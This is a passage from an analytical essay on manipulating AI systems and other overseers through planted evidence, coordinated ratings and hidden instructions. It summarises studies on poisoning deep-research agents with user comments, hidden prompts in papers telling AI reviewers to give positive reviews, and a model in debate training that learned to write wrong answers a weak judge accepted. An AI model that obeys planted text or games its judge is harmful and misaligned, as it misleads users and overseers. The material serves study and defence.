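A developer can weight people by their record, or take a median across them, only if it knows which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic says it separates feedback from user and customer IDs before using it. This protects users' privacy, but 200 votes from one person could then look the same as one vote each from 200 people. A developer could limit the damage and keep much of the privacy by capping the votes it accepts from each account before it removes the IDs.

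## Can interested parties plant the evidence that AI systems read?

A restaurant owner who wants a chatbot to recommend his restaurant can write the praise himself on a page the chatbot is likely to read, without having to rate the chatbot's answers. The praise reaches users because the model finds it while searching the web or reading a document. As Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* points out, this works on the live web without changing the model.

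Unlike the attacker in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, someone who plants text chooses every word. They also don't have to wait for a developer to retrain the model, because the text can start to affect answers once a search engine lists it. They don't need an account with the chatbot company, so a cap on votes per account won't stop them. But planted text usually loses its effect when somebody deletes it, while votes can leave a lasting change in the model.

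### From a comment to a recommendation

Deep-research agents are AI systems that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, showed how a single comment can end up in such a report:

1. Someone adds a sentence praising a restaurant to an online discussion about food in Austin, Texas.
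2. A user asks an agent for the best Mexican food near Austin, and the agent turns the question into several web searches.
3. The search engine returns the discussion among its results, and the agent receives a short excerpt or the full text.
4. The agent stores the passages it finds useful, with the address of the page each one came from.
5. It writes its report, recommends the restaurant and cites the discussion.

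In one example, an agent's report described Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, as "highly recommended" and cited a discussion on Reddit, where anyone can post.

A person reading that discussion could have seen that only one commenter mentioned Sol Azteca and checked whether the account had posted about anything else. An excerpt of about 25 words contains few such clues, and the finished report contains none. The report links its recommendation to a real forum for local diners, and the phrase "highly recommended" suggests that several people agreed.

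These clues matter because people discount claims from those with something to gain. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents are similarly wary, cites research showing that people find a scientific study less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

### How often the planted sentence got through

Zhang and colleagues tested three openly available agents on 176 questions about 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a Comcast subscription. For each topic, they chose a user-written page that the agent had often retrieved. Their software added a sentence promoting an invented product or business to that search result before the agent received it, so they posted nothing online.

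| Agent | Received the planted sentence | Named the invented product in its report | Named it, among runs that received the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

One page could affect so many reports because the agents kept finding the same pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved.

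The agents named promoted products less often on some topics. When they received a sentence promoting an invented alternative to the AAA roadside assistance service, they named the alternative in 45% to 100% of reports. For an invented cryptocurrency, the range was 0% to 30%, perhaps because the model was more likely to discount claims about unknown investments.

In this test the planted sentence always appeared in the excerpt, whereas a real search engine might show a different part of the page. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit discussions with a longer planted passage at the end. Agents given this passage named the invented product in 30% to 53% of reports, even though the passage made up less than 4% of the text they received.

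Real attacks may succeed less often. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people rely on advice from strangers, and did not test how long a planted comment would survive before moderators removed it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. A stronger model might be less likely to recommend a restaurant that only one person has mentioned.

The results for commercial products are less clear, because testing them would have meant posting false claims on the live web. On the same 176 questions, 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research. So Gemini looks more exposed to planted claims, though an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

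People have already tried this outside the laboratory. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said their community was under attack and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, with a planted recommendation for a compound that does not exist. The compound appeared in 46 of the reports.

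### Trying to filter it out

The simplest defence was to block eight large sites that carry user-written pages. This kept planted comments on those sites from reaching the agent, but it also kept out honest advice, and a planter could move to a smaller forum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse. The scores fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, so their case depends on losses that an AI grader may overlook, such as local knowledge that exists only on forums. Judging by their figures, blocking seems to offer protection with little loss in report quality for questions where that knowledge adds little.

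Filters that look for strange text did not work. Some older attacks on AI systems used garbled strings of words, to which a language model assigns low probability. The planted sentences were slightly smoother than real comments, so a filter against improbable text would have removed real comments more often than planted sentences.

Checking the finished reports didn't help either. A report with a planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than two clean reports on related questions were to each other. The planted recommendation changed only a sentence or so, and the agent had rewritten it in its own style.

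A language model could also judge each retrieved passage. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything. They did not measure how many planted passages it would catch.

### Instructions that only a machine reads

Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI systems in their scientific papers. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers give the papers to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (July 2025) documented papers with such instructions. The instructions in ten papers were only to write a positive review, in three only to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports 18 such papers in total, some with detailed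 instructions for the whole evaluation.

One method was to print the instruction in white on a white page, so that a person would not see it but software would still extract it with the rest of the text. The trick depends on the chatbot reading text that the reviewer doesn't see. Reviewers already know that authors want their papers accepted, and anyone who saw the instruction would recognise it as cheating.

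It is less clear that the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that real authors had used, an instruction to write a positive review without any criticism. The model still criticised the paper. It gave a very high rating, but it had also done so without the instruction.

*ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a test by Keuper, using 1,000 conference papers and several models, that found a much stronger effect. Simple hidden instructions raised ratings sharply, sometimes to perfect scores. Keuper also found that many models leaned towards acceptance even without hidden instructions, which may explain why a small test can miss the effect. If an AI reviewer gives nearly every paper 9 out of 10, a hidden instruction can add only one point to most ratings, but those ratings are also of little use to an editor.

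Hidden instructions are easier to deal with than planted claims, because an editor can use software to find and remove invisible text. That doesn't stop authors from exaggerating their results in the visible text.

### Do chatbots repeat propaganda?

Governments plant text on a far larger scale. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data. Articles that get into training data change the model itself, as feedback does, but a chatbot can also find the same articles through a web search.

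The network, known as Pravda, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that it targeted chatbots more than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". In their audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

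Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the false claim. Most of the other 30 cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the sites as one side of a genuine disagreement.

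Among later studies, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, covered Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the British think tank Demos tested claims from a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary company. NPR ran the most recent test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), with NewsGuard.

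| Study | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cited any source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD | Cited "state-aligned" media, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| Nilsson-Julien | Endorsed the fake group's claims or treated them as legitimate | 17% |
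| NPR | Failed to debunk a false story clearly | about 25% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study counted. An answer can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or cite Al Jazeera for an accurate report, so the 57% is not a rate of false answers. FDD itself found that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. Only two links in the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas collected led to the Pravda network.

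The results also depend on the questions asked. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, but in 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, and say that the NewsGuard audit relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. In their own test, chatbots linked to Pravda sites 34 times, always in response to questions about obscure claims and never when asked about widely debunked ones, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

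They also accuse the audit of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. That objection looks weaker, because the audit counted the two separately. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the audit classed 48% of answers as debunking the claim and 18% as inconclusive.

The choice of questions alone can produce most of such a gap. If chatbots repeated 30% of obscure false claims but only 2% of famous ones, a study with ten obscure questions and three famous ones would find a rate of 24%. With three obscure questions and ten famous ones, it would find 8% for the same chatbots. How often ordinary users see propaganda depends on what they ask, which the chatbot companies know and outside researchers mostly don't.

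Alyukov and colleagues attribute the false answers to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to a deliberate campaign against AI. They point out that the Pravda sites translate all kinds of pro-Kremlin material instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. The two explanations are compatible, and Sadeghi's own *AI and Data Voids* (2025) discusses propaganda that exploits such gaps. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because no reliable outlet will have covered it until a fact-checker hears of it.

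A chatbot can flag an author's interest or miss it, as happened with a false story about a petition to remove Taiwan's president. In the NPR test, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But NewsGuard found that DeepSeek repeated the claim from an article by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. Many readers would recognise Sputnik, but AmigoNews would probably have fooled some of them too.

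Chatbots may still be safer than ordinary search. NPR found that they left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries that search engines display did worse than the links. Google objected that people rarely ask the kind of questions NPR used.

### How planting differs from denouncing

Unlike a denunciation, planted text often accuses nobody. If planted text leads an agent to recommend Sol Azteca, it harms the diners who take the advice and the restaurants the agent would otherwise have named. The owners of those restaurants will never know why they lost a few customers, so fear of retaliation does little to deter planting.

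Unlike a denouncer, who gains from the removal of one enemy, someone who plants a claim can gain a little from every answer that repeats it. Suppose that 10,000 people a year ask AI systems where to eat in a city, and that a planted comment gets a restaurant into 1% of the answers. If one in ten of those 100 people spends enough to earn the owner $20, the comment brings in $200 a year. Deceiving an overseer can therefore be worthwhile even if it ignores planted text 99% of the time.

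The same text can also mislead many overseers at once. STORM and Co-STORM, which used the same search service, both frequently retrieved the same 37 user-written pages. A user who checks one agent's answer against another's may therefore see the same planted claim twice and mistake it for corroboration.

Planted text can still accuse a particular person. For example, one claim Alyukov and colleagues tested was that an official in Ukraine's defence ministry had stolen $46 million. Reliable outlets will usually investigate an accusation against a government, but few people have written anything about a private citizen. If an employer or landlord asks an AI system to look up an applicant, one page by a former business partner could be most of what it finds.

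## Which ways of checking reports resist manipulation?

A second report can turn a weak accusation into a strong one or add nothing, depending on where the second informant got the information. Armies face this problem with denunciations, and users face it with AI agents. If two agents have read the same planted comment, their answers count as only one piece of evidence.

### What a second report is worth

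In the imaginary village of 1,000 people, 20 help the rebels, and informants denounce 30% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent. Someone they name has a 23% chance of being guilty. Now add another group of informants who are just as accurate and have no contact with the first group. Both groups will name a given rebel helper 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and a given innocent villager only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). Among the people whom both groups name,

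share who are guilty = *pa*² / (*pa*² + (1 − *p*)*b*²) = 82%.

The odds of guilt start at 1 to 49. Each independent report multiplies them by 15, because informants are fifteen times as likely to name a guilty villager as an innocent one. One report brings the odds to 15 to 49, and two bring them to 225 to 49.

If the second report comes from the first informant's brother, who backs every accusation his family makes, he would have named the man whether the man was guilty or innocent. His report therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 1, and the chance of guilt stays at 23%.

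Even occasional copying makes matching reports much weaker evidence. If the second informant repeats the first one's accusation one time in ten and otherwise judges independently, the chance of guilt after two matching reports falls from 82% to 49%. Informants who have never met can also make the same mistake. If the whole district distrusts schoolteachers, two strangers may both denounce an innocent one.

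Requiring corroboration also means catching fewer rebel helpers. An army that acts only when both groups name someone will catch about 2 of the 20, compared with 6 if it acts on one group's word.

### When accounts are cheap

An AI system that receives two matching tips through a web form usually can't see whether they came from strangers, brothers or one person with two accounts, but it can look for signs of a common source. Indicator, a news site, found several such signs when it analysed five X accounts that worked to remove Community Notes from Conservative politicians' posts during the 2024 UK election. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election. The group sometimes posted identical text, and it voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts it was protecting. Notes disappeared from 84 posts at a higher rate than usual, although some of the group's objections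 were correct.

Anyone can now ask a language model to write the same accusation in ten different styles, so checking for identical wording will catch only careless groups. Timing and voting records are harder to disguise, but they take months to build up. They are little help with police tips, because most people who send one do it only once.

An overseer can make extra accounts harder to create. For example, X requires AI programs that write notes to use an account with a verified phone number (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). This limits how many accounts one person can run, but it doesn't stop people with close ties, such as members of the same family, from each using their own phone to verify an account.

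An overseer is safer choosing its sources than waiting for volunteers. If a group controls 1% of all accounts and a company picks two raters at random, the chance that both belong to the group is 1 in 10,000. Random selection can protect ratings of a chatbot's answers but not denunciations, because a randomly chosen resident probably knows nothing about the accused.

Asking several AI models to check a report may add little, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single AI judge identified whether answers were correct 89.55% of the time. Three judges of that accuracy with independent errors would reach about 97% by majority vote, but the best panel of three reached only 89.61%.

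### Accusers who fear standing alone

A rule that requires corroboration also affects what people do before anyone reports anything. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, analysed this with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, a boss has the opportunity to abuse each of two employees, and each employee knows only whether he abused her. The employees decide at the same time whether to accuse him. Three things matter to them:

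- they want an abuser punished
- they risk retaliation, which is worse if the accusation fails
- they may have private reasons, perhaps slight ones, for wanting him convicted or acquitted whatever he did.

A judge convicts the boss if the accusations make it likely enough that he abused at least one employee. The penalty far exceeds what he gains from the abuse.

Under these assumptions, Pei and Strulovici prove that the judge will convict only if both employees accuse the boss. If a single accusation could ever be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the penalty is so severe that the boss would never abuse anyone. But a judge who knew that would dismiss every accusation as false, so the boss could abuse employees without risking conviction.

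Since one accusation can't convict the boss, he can abuse one employee at little risk as long as he doesn't abuse the other. The abused employee can work this out, so she expects her colleague to have nothing to report and fears being the only accuser. An employee he didn't abuse has more reason to think that he abused her colleague and that the colleague will speak up, which makes a false accusation safer for her if she holds a grudge.

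Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Say that a conviction is worth 10 to an abused employee and that accusing the boss alone costs her 5. If *r* is the chance that her colleague also accuses him, she will speak up only when

10*r* > 5(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* must be above one in three. If she thinks it is 20%, she stays silent. An employee with a grudge, to whom a conviction is worth only 6, needs a chance above 45%. If she thinks it is 50%, she accuses him. In the full model, abused employees remain more likely to accuse the boss than others are, but the difference shrinks towards nothing as the penalty grows.

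The opposite happens with a single possible victim, where a severe penalty makes her report highly informative and abuse rare. In an earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), adding employees makes the boss more likely to offend and makes even unanimous accusations weaker evidence against him.

Pei and Strulovici mainly recommend judging each accusation separately and convicting only if a particular offence is likely enough. Each employee then doesn't need to guess what the other will do. However, some verdicts will look unfair. A court that requires 90% certainty will acquit a man who is 80% likely to have committed each of two independent offences, although the chance that he committed at least one is 96%. The same court will convict a man who is 91% likely to have committed the only offence he is accused of.

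If separate judgments are impractical, a lower penalty can help, because the judge can then sometimes convict on one accusation. Fewer bosses then offend in the model, but those who do may abuse more people. Paying an employee who is the only one to accuse the boss would offset her fear of retaliation, but it would cost money and give the boss and his employees an opportunity to collude. An organisation could instead put fewer people under each boss.

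The surveys that Pei and Strulovici cite support their assumptions, including that many offences go unreported, but do not test their conclusions. The argument also requires each witness to see a different offence. Two villagers who watch the same man carry food to the rebels have good reason to expect each other's support. The theory may fit a ride-hailing company that suspends drivers after three complaints a year, since a driver who knows the rule can mistreat two passengers and then behave. But passengers who complain through an app have little to fear if no one else complains, so the company would face only the part of the problem that comes from drivers' behaviour.

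### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses a different kind of corroboration. X displays a user's correction, called a note, only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software then looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings under this model:

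expected rating = general mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software infers a person's viewpoint from which notes they have liked before. In practice, the inferred viewpoint roughly matches the political left and right. The last term is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

Only the note's quality, which must exceed about 0.40, can earn it a place under the post. To see why, take a general mean of 0.4, raters of average leniency, and viewpoints of −1 for the left and +1 for the right. Two notes get these ratings:

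| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Number of raters (left, right) | 50, 50 | 90, 10 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.4 |
| Note's quality | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Note B has the higher average because many more people on the left rated it. But the model attributes much of their enthusiasm to shared politics, which leaves note B with a quality of only 0.2, so X would display only note A. Another thousand supporters on the left would not change that. *Gaming Consensus* describes the viewpoint term as absorbing one-sided support.

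The method works as corroboration because people on the left and right seldom have the same motive for approving a note. But it still measures approval, and both sides can approve of the same mistake. It also needs a long record of each person's ratings, which ICE doesn't have for people who send one anonymous tip.

### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because writers can link to good sources.

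X displays few notes, however. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some notes take days, which raises the average above the usual wait. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that helpful notes took an average of 21.7 hours to win approval after they were written, but half took no more than 6.2 hours. It also takes time for someone to write a note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote one and another 7.2 hours of voting. Most readers have moved on by then. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by the time a post reaches its half-life.

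Community Notes still left most false posts uncorrected in 2026. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined about 19,000 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. People wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false, and X displayed one on 27.5% of those, so about 7% of the posts judged false carried a visible correction. The figure was about 1.6% for posts that Grok judged true, and more than a third of the notes displayed on those posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok makes mistakes too, but the difference suggests that Community Notes misses far more false posts than it wrongly corrects true ones. In October 2026, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections (*X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

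Requiring opposing sides to agree before a note appears means that a group has to win over its opponents to publish a false one. But it also gives each side something close to a veto, because a group can hide a true note just by continuing to disagree. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none won enough support to appear.

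Simulations by Truong and colleagues show the same weakness. They ran X's published software on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters whose true opinions they knew. Under realistic conditions, the software left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently voted against notes they thought helpful, it published no helpful notes. Below that level, a filter for unreliable raters caught most of the dishonest ones, but above it they shifted the consensus that the filter relied on. Real raters may behave differently. *Gaming Consensus*, which X staff helped write, found that small coordinated groups could also get some poor notes displayed, and X has since introduced countermeasures.

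### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Miller and colleagues found that X's main AI writer alone produced 52% of the displayed notes in June.

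In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) posted 1,614 notes from their own AI program over three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, and it shrank faster on the right. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings.

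R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the opposite across the whole platform. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But the think tank compared notes on different posts. AI writers work on posts that users have already asked someone to check, and those posts probably attract more votes. Voting remained slow, taking a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones.

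AI writers weaken one of the system's protections. X trains its AI writer on past ratings and uses other models to discard drafts that raters would probably reject. This should improve the notes, but it also trains the writer to produce what people on both sides will accept, which is not always true. A single program that writes half of the displayed notes can also repeat one mistake across thousands of posts. Raters could still reject those notes, but only if they know enough to notice the mistake.

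### Hearing both sides from AI systems

An overseer that lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can ask someone to argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate a question before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. They hoped the side defending the truth would expose the other's errors, much as paid advocates can in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

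Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Short debates about reading-comprehension questions failed to help judges in 2022. In a 2023 experiment, debaters quoted from a story that the judge could not read, and debate worked better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found the same with AI debaters. But quoting a hidden text helps the judge find evidence, which is easier than helping the judge reason. On tasks without hidden text, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

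Consultancy often does badly because experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An overseer that hears only from a denouncer is in much the same position.

The newest experiments are more encouraging for human judges than for AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Even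 after the debate, judges chose the wrong statement 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

Most of the AI judges in the same study did not make similar gains. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and could be talked out of correct beliefs.

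*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it was right, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes. The judge also checked less when it had a critic's opinion, and summarised the disagreement instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that hearing an opponent helps when the judge tries to verify the objection, such as a claim that a particular input makes the program fail. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

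Debaters can also win with arguments that exploit people's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that in 121 of 196 cases (62%), human judges sided with the debater who used such an argument. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the groups were small.

Training gives AI systems more opportunity to learn such tricks, because a developer rewards whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak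 accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic too, capping each critique at 150 words. This fixed the problem but left less room to explain a subtle error.

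### Checking a sample directly

Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling only because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of the debate training. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen steady improvement. An overseer can similarly protect itself by checking a random sample of reports against facts that no informant supplies.

An overseer can estimate the share of false reports by investigating a few hundred chosen at random. If 30% of reports are false, a sample of 100 will usually give an estimate within 9 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 400 will usually come within about 4.5. This accuracy hardly depends on the total number of reports. Spending an eight-hour day on each of 400 tips would add just over 1% to the staff time ICE already allows for a year's tips. Some tips would remain unresolved after a day's work, and ICE would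 have to report them separately instead of counting them as true or false.

A sample is less good at catching individual liars. If an overseer checks 5% of reports, someone who lies once has a 95% chance of escaping a check, but someone who lies 20 times has only a 36% chance of escaping every time. The choice of which reports to check must be unpredictable, or people will behave well only when they expect a check.

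X tests AI note writers before admitting them, but the test doesn't check whether their notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues explain that a new writer must pass three automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that raters have liked. Of 65 accounts that began the test, only 5 failed the last check, while 13 never submitted 50 notes. The test keeps out broken programs and people who lose interest, but a note can pass with a working link to a page that doesn't support it.

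The evidence must also come from a source the informant couldn't tamper with. The Düsseldorf police checked a denunciation by searching the building worker's sofa, where the denouncer had planted the evidence. A visa record is better evidence because a jealous neighbour can't edit it. A developer can check a mathematical answer against a known solution and check computer code by running it. Research advice and political summaries have no such test, so a developer may have to pay experts to investigate a few answers thoroughly.

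Checking whether reports are true still won't reveal whom the informants chose to leave out. The army that seized only one feuding family's rifles could have discovered the bias only by searching some houses that nobody had reported, which would have meant forcing its way into innocent people's homes. A social media company can do the equivalent with much less harm by reviewing a random sample of unreported posts to see whether one group's posts break the rules as often as another's but attract far fewer reports.

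## Which incentives make honest reporting worthwhile?

An overseer that can check only a few reports may still discourage lying if liars have enough to lose. Suppose that a false report is worth *g* to its author if it goes undetected, and costs him *F* if the overseer exposes it. If *c* is the chance of exposure, then

liar's expected gain = (1 − *c*)*g* − *cF*.

Lying stops being worthwhile when

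*c* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

Suppose a landlord would gain 50 by getting a tenant into trouble with a false tip, and would pay a fine of 500 if the overseer found out. To deter him, the overseer has to expose just over 9% of such lies. If a check exposes only 80% of lies, the overseer has to check about 11% of reports at random. If the landlord would gain only 5, checking little more than 1% is enough, so an overseer can save effort by concentrating on the reports that could most benefit the people who make them.

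A landlord who uses a throwaway account loses nothing when the overseer exposes him. With *F* at zero, the landlord would break even if the overseer caught every lie and profit if it missed any. Cheap accounts are almost as bad. *Gaming Consensus*, the study of attacks on Community Notes, put the price of an X account at about $3. If a lie is worth $50 and the liar risks only a $3 account, the overseer must expose 94% of lies, which is impossible if its checks miss a fifth of them. The overseer could ask for a refundable deposit, or give new accounts little influence until they have a record worth keeping. But these measures also discourage a witness who has one thing to report and will never use the system again.

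Penalties for lying can also deter honest informants, because investigators make mistakes. If investigators wrongly conclude that 5% of the honest reports they check are lies, then with 11% of reports checked and a fine of 500, an honest witness faces an expected loss of about 2.8. She will keep quiet if reporting a crime is worth only 2 to her. A fine of 5,000 would let the overseer check just over 1% of reports, but her expected loss would rise slightly, to 3.1. Harsher penalties therefore save the overseer work without making honest reporting safer. More careful investigators would make it safer, as would punishing only deliberate lies, although intent is hard to prove. Like the warning on ICE's form, a penalty for lying does not deter malicious reports that are true.

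### Penalties and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, penalizes repeated bad reports. Online platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Platforms must consider the share of a person's notices that were unfounded as well as the number, so the rule does not automatically penalize people who report a lot.

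A suspension matters to a charity that regularly reports illegal posts under its own name, but not to a group with spare accounts, like the Vietnamese network Meta removed. Under the Act, most notices should include a name and email address, but anyone can make up a name and open a new email account.

The suspension rule is also limited to notices about illegal content and complaints against a platform's decisions. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Someone who wants a critic banned can report a breach of those terms instead, and the platform decides for itself whether to punish false reports.

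The Act also gives accurate informants a status they can lose. An expert organisation can apply to a national regulator to become a "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must handle first. The regulator can withdraw this status from an organisation that submits too many inaccurate notices. Trusted flaggers must be independent of the platforms, but they need not be independent of others who gain when a platform removes something. The Act's preamble encourages industry associations to apply. An association could send only accurate notices and still use its priority to target its members' competitors, much as the villager with a friend at the army post had only one family's rifles seized.

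Appeals help meet the deterrence condition by reducing what a liar gains. If a banned user gets her account back within a day, the person who falsely reported her may gain 10 instead of 50. With the same penalty of 500, the platform then needs to expose only 2% of lies. But a successful appeal doesn't penalize the false reporter unless the platform traces the mistake back to him.

According to the Commission's figures, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. The figures also include decisions that were not prompted by a user's report.

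Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases. The bodies often lack the evidence they need. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in question. Users may not know much more than the dispute bodies do. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, mostly about poorly explained decisions and awkward systems for reporting illegal content. A user who doesn't know why she lost her account can hardly show that a rival organised the complaints against her.

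### Hotlines that stopped taking anonymous calls

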